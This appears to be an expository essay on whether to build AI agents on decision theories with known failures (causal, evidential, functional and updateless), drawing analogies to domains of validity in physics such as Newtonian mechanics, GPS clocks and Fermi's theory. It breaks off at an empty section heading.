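# When it is safe to build an agent on a decision theory with known failures

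## Decision theories, their known failures, and what it means to build one in

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but possibly a company or a computer program. The orthodox theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, amounts to one rule: when outcomes are uncertain, prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability.

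Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. The encyclopedia illustrates the scale with holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok must count as 3/4, since 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. These values reflect the agent's own preferences, and the maxim doesn't rule out terrible ones.

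Someone who programs an agent has to settle details that a philosopher can leave open, because the program needs some way of ranking its options. Every well-developed decision theory has counterexamples. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes evidential and causal decision theory as the leading contenders and notes that both face them. The alternative the paper proposes has since attracted counterexamples too. In this report, a case is a known failure of a theory if many people judge the theory's advice in it to be wrong, or if the advice leaves the agent worse off by some stated measure.

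### Four readings of one formula

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from a formula that the rival theories share. In slightly simpler notation it is

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o)

where a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(o if a) is the probability of o in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. Nobody in this dispute objects to the multiplying and adding. The quarrel is over "if".

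Under causal decision theory (CDT), "if" means cause and effect:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

Causal decision theory chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The symbol do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to a in a causal diagram, cutting the arrows that lead into it, and recomputing only what lies downstream. Soares works through a small case in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. A fortune teller reliably reads people's destinies from their palms, and a client can pay $10 for surgery that gives him a lucky palm. A good destiny is worth $100, a bad one is worth $10, and the two are equally likely. Surgery changes the palm and the fortune but not the destiny. A client who reasons causally therefore expects $45 with the surgery and $55 without it, and declines it.

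Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces the intervention with ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of o given that the agent does a. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility when the act is treated as evidence about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as choosing the act that would be the best news if the agent learned it had taken it.

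Functional decision theory (FDT) is their own proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the safety of advanced AI. It keeps Pearl's operator and applies it somewhere else:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

The agent supposes that its decision procedure F, given input x, produces output a. It then imagines how everything that depends on that output would change, including what copies of the procedure do and what other people predict it will do. It chooses the output that would be best wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure. The situation is like that of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too.

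Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, ranks whole policies. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ P₀(o if π) · U(o)

and then does whatever π prescribes for the observation it has in fact made. P₀ stands for the agent's probabilities before it observed anything, so the rule is to follow the policy that looked best at that point. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, UDT amounts to doing what one would have committed to without the benefit of any observations.

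FDT and UDT are not sharply distinct. The "if" in Dai's rule still has to be interpreted, and people have done so in more than one way. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they too prefer a version that chooses among policies.

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) suggests that the differences between the main decision theories are probably inconsequential in most situations. It adds that AI may expose these differences more often, because software is easy to copy and successful software normally exists in many copies.

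### The case against each

In 1969, Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, the case that is a problem for causal decision theory (CDT). An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

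Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. Nothing the agent does now can affect what the predictor did, so under CDT one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is. Under EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. FDT gives the same two values for a different reason. The prediction depends on the output of the agent's procedure, so an agent who imagines a different output must also imagine a different prediction. Because the predictor can follow a CDT agent's reasoning, CDT agents mostly get $1,000.

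Soares thinks this is a failure. He prefers a version without a predictor, in which a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.) The CDT program and its copy both defect, so both do worse than if they had cooperated. Soares calls this a "known failure mode". Cases like these, in which something else in the world depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's decision, are called Newcomb-like problems.

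Many philosophers disagree with him. The standard defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to James Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, the million was never available to the two-boxer, and she took all the money that was. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) lists Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and Joyce among those who accept that defecting against a perfect copy is rational, and Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit among those who reject it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, counts Newcomb cases as support for CDT but grants that examples from Arif Ahmed support EDT.

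Yudkowsky and Soares answer Joyce by pointing out that the predictor responds only to what she expects the agent to do, not to how it reasons, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They regard a problem as fair when its outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, and not on which theory led it to do so. By that test Newcomb's problem is fair, but a problem in which the predictor paid people for being evidentialists would not be.

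XOR blackmail is a problem case for EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a letter from him. He sends the letter only if exactly one of "the rumour is true" and "she will pay" holds, which is what logicians call XOR. So she gets the letter only if the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she will not. The letter explains all this, and once it arrives she must decide whether to pay.

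Once she has the letter, the house is sound if she pays and has termites if she refuses. Under EDT she therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. But whether the house had termites was settled before the letter was sent. If the chance of termites is q, an agent disposed to refuse loses q × $1,000,000 on average. An agent disposed to pay loses a further (1 − q) × $1,000 on average, because she receives the letter and pays whenever the house is sound. Agents who follow CDT or FDT refuse.

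Soares and Fallenstein earlier described a version with higher stakes. A trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million under the same scheme. If the program follows evidential decision theory, it pays in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the payment as a plain mistake, and they argue that the usual repair, Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", does not prevent it. The defence holds that an agent who knows her own motives well enough will stop treating her act as evidence about its hidden causes, but here she pays even with perfect self-knowledge. A defender of EDT can reply that, among people holding the letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites, and that one-boxers cite just this sort of record against two-boxers. The fault also lies partly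 in when the agent applies conditional probabilities. If she applies them to whole policies before any letter comes, refusing wins by (1 − q) × $1,000, so an updateless evidentialist refuses to pay.

The most quotable objections to FDT come from *On Functional Decision Theory* by Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his complaints. Suppose a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if exposed, and he can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain that he will never be in such a position again. An FDT agent refuses to pay because blackmailers leave alone agents who refuse, and a UDT agent refuses for much the same reason. Schwarz finds this insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer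 avoid it. But he admits that this is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

His stranger case, Procreation, tests FDT by its own standard, how well its followers fare. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", he would quite possibly not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So the FDT agent has children, and leads a much worse life than a CDT agent would in his place.

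People's opinions of FDT depend more on their community than on the arguments. MacAskill writes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many in the rationality community around the website LessWrong take the theory very seriously, but that academic decision theorists do not.

A more basic problem is that FDT is hard to program. To evaluate an act it will not take, an FDT agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Ordinary mathematics can't settle what would follow, because anything follows from a false mathematical premise. Schwarz notes that box B would then be empty, and would contain a million, and would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has an accurate map of what depends on what. They call constructing such maps perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Soares and Fallenstein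 raise a similar but milder objection to CDT, that it isn't obvious how to identify a single item called "the agent's action" in a machine made of transistors. Still, people can write working CDT programs today, while nobody has written down a general procedure for FDT.

### Following a rule and installing one

These disputes all concern an agent who is already in the situation, whereas a designer decides how the agent will choose before the situation arises. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act rational, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. Someone can accept CDT as the criterion and still refuse to build a machine that runs it.

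A designer writes the code before any predictor reads it, so her choice of code is among the causes of the prediction. If we apply CDT to her choice of program in Newcomb's problem, installing one that one-boxes has an expected value of $990,000, because it causes the predictor to fill box B with probability 0.99. Installing one that two-boxes has an expected value of $11,000. A designer who fully accepts CDT should therefore, by her own theory, install the one-boxer.

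Supporters of two-boxing do not dispute this. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He has a drastic kind of commitment in mind, in which a person turns their future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. This would be a peculiar thing for a person to attempt, but building a system that carries out a plan is a programmer's job.

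Soares and Fallenstein show that the right choice under CDT can depend on whether a program is changed before or after it is copied. In their example, two copies of a program are about to play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Under CDT, a programmer who can alter one copy after the copying should make it defect, because the change won't affect the other copy. If she writes the program before the copying, she should make it cooperate, because both copies will inherit whatever she writes.

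Oesterheld writes in a footnote that even people who have identified the right decision theory for themselves may want to implement a different one in an AI. One of his reasons is that neither CDT nor EDT recommends itself, since an agent following either would, given the chance, change into something slightly different. Convinced evidentialists and convinced causalists therefore have the same reason to hesitate before building their own theory into an AI.

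Schwarz argues that whether an engineer should build an FDT agent depends on the environment. If somebody is out to punish agents that use FDT, a wise engineer will not build one. For a world like ours he would build "a CDT agent who cares what happens to others". His example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Each gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and her twin gets ten. If each twin minds the other's sentence as much as her own, she looks at total years served. When her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. When her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Changing the agent's values therefore achieves what others want a new decision theory to achieve.

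Schwarz concedes that his agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't much bother him because he thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. Soares disagrees, writing that "Newcomblike problems aren't a special case. They're the norm." For a designer, this disagreement matters more than the one about rationality. Unlike that one, it is about how often these problems arise, which someone could estimate.

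A recent proposal tries to use the distinction to settle the dispute. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied suggests that the people behind FDT and UDT have really been studying what it would have been good to commit to in advance, rather than decision theory. He calls this subject commitment theory and invites readers to make one "great commitment" now, to always act as they would have wished they had committed to act.

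He tries it on a hard case adapted from MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes. The left box visibly holds a live bomb, and the right holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A predictor, now dead, put the live bomb there only because he expected the agent to go right, and the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. An FDT agent goes left and burns to death. Many people find this absurd as a judgement about what is rational in front of a live bomb, but it is at least intelligible as the downside of a commitment that saves hours of cleaning in all but one in a trillion trillion cases.

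Schmied does not prefer this framing himself, because he thinks the act that looks irrational on the spot is the correct one. A commenter on his post wrote that the rational algorithm to choose doesn't output the rational act, and compared this to the conflict between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, and rule utilitarianism, which judges the rule behind it. Schmied replied that he disagreed. A designer doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because by Schmied's account the practical recommendations are the same either way.

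The theories still disagree about what to install when a predictor has already formed a view of the agent, perhaps from an earlier version of the software. A designer's code can influence only the predictions that people make after she writes it, so a designer who accepts CDT will treat the existing view as fixed.

### Three things called hard-coding

People who worry about "hard-coding" a decision theory can mean different things. The most literal is writing the rule out as a program. Soares gives CDT as a list of steps that is already nearly code: identify the node for the agent's action, list the available acts, identify the payoff, set the action node to each act in turn and compute the expected payoff, then take the act with the highest expected payoff. Soares and Fallenstein remark that many narrow AI systems implicitly use CDT as "decision networks". An engineer who writes out a rule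 this way can at least read what she has built and look up where it fails.

A designer can also fix an agent's decision rule without writing one, and perhaps without realising it, through the objective she trains the agent on. Oesterheld models reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as an agent that cares only about its score from an overseer. The overseer scores each act by its expected utility, which she can calculate as E[U | a], following evidential decision theory, or as E[U | do(a)], following causal decision theory. If she sees only the act and not its result, her formula determines whether the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. If she sees the result, for instance by counting the money, both formulas give the same score, and the agent's behaviour depends on how the agent itself maximises that score.

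A rule can also be built in in the sense that the agent cannot revise it, which is independent of how the rule got there. An agent with access to its own source code might delete a rule that its programmers wrote out in full, while an agent that learned its rule in training might have no way to change it. Oesterheld mentions leaving such changes to the AI as an alternative to choosing its final theory in advance.

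For questions of safety, it is useful to call a decision rule hard-coded if the designer fixes it in the agent's design, through code or training, so that the agent applies the rule but does not choose it. The designer also needs to know whether the agent can later remove the rule, which is a separate property of the design.

Her question can now be put exactly. Suppose she fixes a rule R in an agent. Let s range over the kinds of situation the agent may meet, let P(s | R) be the probability of meeting s, and let H(R, s) be the harm when R gives a bad answer there. The expected harm from the known failures is

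Σ P(s | R) · H(R, s)

The probability depends on R because predictors and blackmailers pick their targets by how those targets will respond. Harm differs from loss, which is the expected utility the agent gives up by its choice. When the trading program pays the researcher $100 million, its owners are poorer, whatever its utility function. Where theorists disagree about whether R has gone wrong, as in Newcomb's problem, the size of H depends on whose measure of success the designer adopts. For which agents, situations and stakes is that sum acceptably small?

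## How physics says where an approximate theory holds

Physicists have known since 1905 that Newton's mechanics is false, but engineers still use it to design bridges and plot spacecraft trajectories. People accept this because anyone who doubts a Newtonian answer can estimate its error. An agent's designer would like a similar estimate of how much harm a decision rule's known failures will do.

The physicist Charles Misner has tentatively settled on the name "certified theories" for theories like Newton's, according to Physics Today's *Should scientists think harder about explaining the concept "theory"?* (2015). He means theories that scientists go on using because better theories confirm them within known limits. Such theories are "immune from worry about falsification by a future experiment", because experiments have already falsified them. By contrast, the theory that burning things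 give off a substance called phlogiston is not correct within any limits.

### What Newton's formula leaves out

In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In special relativity the energy is

E = mc² · (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. The two formulas don't look much alike. To compare them, write x for v²/c² and expand the awkward part as a series: 1/√(1 − x) = 1 + ½x + ⅜x² + (5/16)x³ + … Subtracting 1 and multiplying by mc² gives

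E = ½mv² · (1 + ¾·v²/c² + ⅝·v⁴/c⁴ + …)

Newton's formula is the factor in front of the bracket. It omits the terms after the 1, and at low speeds ¾v²/c² makes up nearly all of their sum.

| Speed | v²/c² | Error estimated from ¾v²/c² | Amount by which the true energy exceeds Newton's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth in its orbit (29.8 km/s) | 0.0000000099 | 7.4 parts in a billion | 7.4 parts in a billion |
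| 0.1c | 0.01 | 0.75% | 0.756% |
| 0.5c | 0.25 | 18.75% | 23.8% |
| 0.9c | 0.81 | 61% | 220% |

The estimate of the error also gets worse as the speed rises, and at 0.9c it is useless. Physicists can instead calculate an upper bound on the error. The coefficients ¾, ⅝, 35/64 and so on keep shrinking, so the whole error can't exceed ¾ · x/(1 − x). At half the speed of light this bound is 25%, just above the true 23.8%. Using the bound, an engineer who can tolerate an error of 1% finds that Newton's formula is good enough up to about 0.115c, or 34,000 km/s. If she can tolerate only one part in a million, the maximum speed drops to about 350 km/s. The domain of validity therefore depends on the user's tolerance as well as on the theory.

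The small parameter is v²/c². It has no units, so its size doesn't depend on the units used to measure speed, as Batterman points out in *Notes to Intertheory Relations in Physics* (2016). The error in Newton's predictions shrinks with it at a known rate. Engineers can measure it in advance with radar, without first settling whether Newton or Einstein was right.

Rosaler (2018), in *The Geometry of Reduction*, gives a more general form for such statements. Take an older model and a better model of the same system. Let x(t) be the older model's prediction for time t, and let y(t) be the better model's prediction, translated into the same terms. Suppose that observers have found the older model accurate to within a margin δ for a time T. If the better model is to cover the same ground, it must satisfy

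|x(t) − y(t)| < 2δ for 0 ≤ t < T

The margin is 2δ because each model may be off by δ, in opposite directions. The inequality usually holds only while the system stays inside a restricted set of states. A full statement of validity should therefore include the states, the size of the error and the length of time.

Rosaler's example is a proton in an electric field. Quantum mechanics is the better theory, but accelerator engineers steer particle beams with the classical force law. This works as long as the proton's wave packet, the region over which its position is spread out, stays narrow compared with the distance over which the field changes. Wave packets spread with time, but those of heavier particles spread more slowly, so the classical description stays accurate for longer.

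### Small errors that add up

The time limit is easy to forget, but the Global Positioning System (GPS) shows why it matters. A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from four satellites, each carrying an atomic clock. Timing errors of more than about 4 nanoseconds put the position off by more than a metre (Ashby 2002, *Relativity and the Global Positioning System*).

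The satellites move at about 4 km/s, for which v²/c² is less than two parts in ten billion. That is far smaller than the figure for the Earth's orbit and negligible in a calculation of kinetic energy, but the clock's error grows over time. The clock loses about 7 microseconds a day compared with one on the ground because it is moving, and gains about 45 because gravity is weaker at that height. The net gain is 38 microseconds a day, in which time light travels about 11 km. At that rate, the error exceeds the 4-nanosecond tolerance in about nine seconds.

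Sources disagree about whether a motorist would see those 11 km of error. Ashby writes that uncorrected clocks would cause navigational errors of more than 11 km within a day, and Pascual-Sánchez, in *Introducing Relativity in Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, agrees. GPS World's *Inside the box* disputes this because a receiver already solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. If every satellite clock gained the same 38 microseconds, the receiver would count the gain as part of its own clock error and still compute the right position, so only people who use GPS to tell the time would be affected.

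GPS World's argument seems correct for satellites in identical circular orbits, and it follows from the four equations that Ashby sets out. But real orbits are slightly elliptical, so each clock is ahead or behind by its own varying amount, up to 45 nanoseconds or about 15 metres of range, and those errors don't cancel. Similarly, a decision rule that overvalues every option by the same amount still picks the best one, but it may not if it overvalues only one option.

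The engineers who launched the first GPS satellite in 1977 knew that its clock would need a correction, but they weren't sure how large it should be or whether it should speed the clock up or slow it down. So they made the correction adjustable over a range that covered every possibility. They ran the clock in orbit for three weeks and measured a shift of 4.425 parts in ten billion, within 1% of the relativistic prediction. They could launch before settling the question because they could measure the error in orbit and then change the setting.

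### A limit that physicists could calculate in advance

Physicists learned where Newton's mechanics fails by finding a better theory. Sometimes they can instead work out where a theory stops holding from its own equations.

In 1933 Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of beta decay, the radioactive process in which a neutron turns into a proton and gives off an electron and a neutrino. In his theory the four particles interact at a single point, with a strength set by a constant, G_F. This constant has the units of one over energy squared, so G_F E² is a pure number, where E is the energy of the process. Willenbrock, in *Higgs Physics*, uses it as the small parameter. The amplitude, whose square gives the probability of the process, is

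A = G_F E² + c′ · G_F² E⁴ + …

where physicists have to get c′ from experiment. At 10 million electronvolts (10 MeV), roughly the top energy of the early experiments, G_F E² is about one part in a billion and the first term is plenty. Near 300 billion electronvolts (300 GeV) it reaches 1. Every term then matters as much as the first, each brings a new unknown number, and in Willenbrock's words "the theory simply becomes useless".

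A sharper way to find the limit is to use the fact that the probabilities of all possible results of a collision must add up to 1. This caps the amplitude, and Fermi's first term exceeds the cap at about 600 GeV. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct theory. *Probing New Physics* gives both this figure and the 300 GeV figure from the size of the corrections.

Both are too generous. Fermi's theory treats the interaction as happening at a point, but a heavy particle, the W boson, carries it. The W has a mass M equivalent to about 80 GeV, and in the simplest process the true amplitude is larger than Fermi's by a factor of 1/(1 − E²/M²). Fermi's theory is therefore off by 1% at 8 GeV and by a third at 40 GeV, although 40 GeV is only a fifteenth of the energy at which the probabilities stop making sense. As *Anomalous Gauge Boson Interactions* explains, the energy of apparent breakdown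 gives only an upper bound on the mass of whatever is missing.

An upper bound can still be very useful. In 1996, before anyone had found the Higgs boson, Willenbrock showed that without something like it, the theory that replaced Fermi's would fail in the same way at about 1.2 trillion electronvolts. Something new therefore had to appear at or below roughly that energy. In 2012 physicists found the Higgs boson at 125 billion electronvolts.

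The bound doesn't indicate how severe the failure will be. Willenbrock's other example is the theory of pions, light particles that interact through the strong nuclear force. It stops being predictive at about 450 MeV, where experimenters find many new particles. No single addition repairs it, so physicists had to build a new theory based on quarks.

A small parameter also does not rule out every kind of error. *The Higgs Boson and its Physics* (2023) describes how Fermi's original interaction failed to account for many beta decays even at low energy, so George Gamow and Edward Teller had to add a second kind of interaction. G_F E² was tiny in those decays, but it measures only the error from ignoring the W boson, so its small size did not show that the theory included every necessary term.

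### Effective theories

Physicists call Fermi's theory an effective theory. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* describes such a theory as one that is approximate by design and captures what is physically relevant in a limited domain. According to *From the two notions of paradigm and reduction between theories* (2020), the physicist Fritz Rohrlich lists the domain of validity as a component of any theory, along with its mathematics and its concepts.

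Effective theories work because of a separation of scales. At energies E far below the mass M of a heavy particle, nobody can produce the particle, and it affects measurements in two ways. It changes the values of constants such as the Fermi constant G_F, which physicists measure anyway, and it adds corrections proportional to powers of E/M. For beta decay at 10 MeV, where the heavy particle is the W boson, E/M is about 1/8,000 and the correction is about the square of that, or 16 parts in a billion. Fermi could therefore describe beta decay very well without knowing that the W existed. Effective theories are less accurate where the scales are closer together, as in much of nuclear physics.

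Philosophers have argued about whether to believe an effective theory or just use it. Porter Williams and others defend a middle position, which *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) calls effective realism. On this view, a theory can give real knowledge of the world at its own scale even though it would be imprudent to think it exactly true. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) discusses a more radical picture, a tower of effective theories with no fundamental theory at the bottom. Many realists prefer to suppose that the tower ends at some minimum length. On both views, physicists can rely on theories of larger scales without knowing the physics at much smaller ones.

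A designer would like to trust a decision rule within its domain, as physicists trust Fermi's theory at low energies, while philosophers keep looking for the final theory. But a decision problem has no obvious counterpart of energy. Processes at much higher energies have little effect on what Fermi's theory describes, whereas a possibility that an agent thinks unlikely can still dominate its choice if the stakes are high enough.

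### Mercury, from 1859 to 1915

Physicists knew about one failure of Newton's theory of gravity for 56 years before anyone could explain it. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was moving forward faster than the pull of the other planets could account for. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, so it takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree.

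Le Verrier had predicted Neptune in 1846 from unexplained wobbles in the orbit of Uranus, and he again kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it wasn't there. In 1894 Asaph Hall changed the theory instead, suggesting that gravity falls off with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. This fitted Mercury but turned out not to fit the Moon. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity without adjusting anything.

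In Einstein's theory the shift per orbit is 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)), where G is Newton's constant, M is the Sun's mass, a is the average of the orbit's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. The small parameter, GM/(c²a), is about 26 parts in a billion for Mercury and about 10 for the Earth.

Before 1915 astronomers had measured an error in Newton's account of Mercury's orbit, but they didn't know what the error depended on, so the theory had no certificate in Misner's sense. Their observations still justified using it for the planets they had watched, but not for predicting what would happen close to a much denser star.

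Decision theory today resembles astronomy in 1890 more than physics in 1920. It has well-described failures and several proposed repairs, some of which cause trouble elsewhere, and its experts don't agree on a successor. Some of them, like Le Verrier, would keep the theory and change its inputs, as Schwarz does when he gives his causal agent a concern for others. A designer can still rely on her experience with the kinds of case she has tested, but she has much less reason to trust the theory outside them.

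### Limits that are not smooth

Relativity turns smoothly into Newton's mechanics as v²/c² falls to zero. Some other pairs of theories are connected by what mathematicians call a singular limit, which a quadratic equation can illustrate. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has two solutions when ε = 0.01, roughly 0.99 and −101, but only one when ε = 0, x = 1. As ε falls from 0.01 toward zero, the first solution approaches 1, while the second moves ever further from zero and has no counterpart at ε = 0.

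In *Theories between theories* (1995), Batterman argues that the step from relativity to Newtonian mechanics is regular, but that the steps from wave optics to ray optics (as the wavelength shrinks) and from quantum to classical mechanics (as Planck's constant goes to zero) are singular. He thinks it reasonable to believe that between each of these two pairs lie further theories that don't quite belong to either side. One example is catastrophe optics, which describes places such as the bright edge of a rainbow, where ray optics gives an infinite brightness.

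Andrew Wayne (2012), in *Emergence and singular limits*, objects to the larger conclusions that some philosophers draw from singular limits. He uses the van der Pol oscillator, a simple nonlinear system, to show that the underlying theory can explain everything about the higher-level behaviour even where the limit is singular. Whether or not Wayne is right about explanation, relying on the simpler theory is risky where the limit is singular, because the two theories may differ greatly even when the parameter is tiny.

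Rosaler argues that people pay too much attention to limits. Taking a limit is one way to show that a newer theory covers an older one's successes, but it can mislead. Setting Planck's constant to zero in the basic equation of quantum mechanics "gives nonsense, not classical mechanics". His longer study, *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018), describes systems in wave optics that do not turn into any system of ray optics, however short the wavelength. He also argues that mathematics alone can't establish whether a newer theory covers an older one's successes, since someone has to find out how accurate the older theory was and in which circumstances.

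This applies to decision theory. Proving that two decision theories agree whenever nobody is predicting the agent does not prove that they nearly agree when somebody is predicting it slightly better than chance.

### Could a theory of rational choice be this precise?

Many people who work on AI safety doubt that decision theory will ever support statements like these. Richard Ngo, one of them, coined the term "realism about rationality" for the view he doubts, that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely on the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo thinks the idea that there is an "ideal" decision theory comes naturally to a realist.

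People often model a human being as an agent with consistent beliefs and goals, which works reasonably well in daily life, and then extrapolate the model to a mind far cleverer than ours. Ngo asks whether this is like using Newton's physics to approximate relativity, which goes wrong only in edge cases, or like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about space. He leans towards the second comparison. He later restated his doubt as one about extremes, saying that fitness is a good concept but "perfect fitness" means nothing, and that perfect rationality may mean nothing either.

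Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks an imprecise theory can support one layer of a complicated system, but that it is very hard to build two or more layers on it. Each layer has to be reliable enough that the people working on the next one can forget about it. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python can ignore how the machine does it, while one who writes in C has to remember that the result may be too large for the space allotted to it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) uses Shah's idea to define a precise theory as one that scales to two or more levels of abstraction, and an imprecise theory as one that scales to at most one. It also reports Shah's prediction that the theories of MIRI, the group behind functional decision theory, will always be imprecise.

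Daniel Filan, who expects a theory of limited reasoners about as neat as electromagnetism, offered as counterexamples the successful companies built on rough theories of management and the governments built on the theory of liberalism. Shah accepted these as things built one level above a theory, which his view allows. Filan also pointed out that computers work even though transistors sometimes fail, because their designers allowed for some failures. A theory with error bounds can therefore support further layers even if it isn't exact. Shah agreed, but said he would be surprised if anyone found error bounds for a theory of rationality tight enough to be useful. He noted that theories of how well deep learning generalises to new data mostly lack such bounds.

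Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, sided with fitness over momentum but didn't think the choice mattered much. He argued that in computer security, confidence comes from an argument that rests on few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than from an accurate model of the attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory of rationality makes it hard even to state them for a system produced by machine learning.

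Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, thought the contrast was weak, because even momentum lacks a clear definition in some curved spacetimes and physicists manage without one. She compared the theory she hopes for to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Programmers rarely get the best method for a problem from complexity theory, but cryptographers can learn from it what kinds of guarantee to expect.

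Rice and Manheim collect further doubts. Paul Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. Daniel Dewey suspects that even a precise theory might be too demanding to run in a practical system. His example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that nobody has managed to apply to real agents. Rice and Manheim also distinguish a theory good enough to build some agent whose behaviour its makers understand from one good enough to predict any agent, however it came about, which people tend to confuse. A designer who builds a fixed rule into her own agent needs only the first kind of theory.

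Most of this argument is about whether a neat theory of rationality exists, but she may need only an error estimate. Engineers who use Newton's mechanics rely on one for a theory they know is false. Rice and Manheim's levels are also related to the physicist's error bars, because the size of a theory's error limits how many levels it can support. Suppose each level of a design multiplies any error by ten, and the top level can tolerate an error of 1%. A theory that is off by one part in a hundred million will support six levels, and a theory that is off by 0.1% will support one. So Shah's doubt about tight bounds is the part of his case that matters most to her. Theorists can test that doubt by trying to derive such bounds, and they have derived some for certain classes of problem.

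### What a decision theory would need

To say of a decision theory what the table above says of Newton's formula, someone would have to supply the following.

- A standard of correctness. Physicists can compare both theories with experiment. Decision theorists have no such test, so the designer has to choose a measure of loss and state it.
- A class of situations, described by features that she can check. "Situations in which the theory works" won't do.
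- A small parameter with no units. A probability would do, or a ratio of differences in utility, but not an amount of utility. The amount by which a predictor beats a coin toss would qualify.
- A bound on the loss that shrinks with the parameter and covers every situation in the class. It should limit the loss and not the number of changed choices, because a choice can flip at a threshold while the values of the options barely move.
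- A way to measure the parameter before the agent acts, without relying on the rule in question. This may be the hardest item, since an agent often can't tell who is predicting it, or how well.
- An allowance for repetition. A small loss per decision can become a large one over millions of decisions, or when thousands of copies make the same mistake at once.
- A warning that comes early enough. A physicist who waited for Fermi's theory to give impossible probabilities would have waited until 600 GeV, when it was already a third off at 40.
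- Some reason to expect the agent to stay inside the class. No planet speeds up because an astronomer is relying on Newton, but a blackmailer may seek out an agent precisely because of the rule it follows.

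## Conditions under which rival decision theories give the same advice

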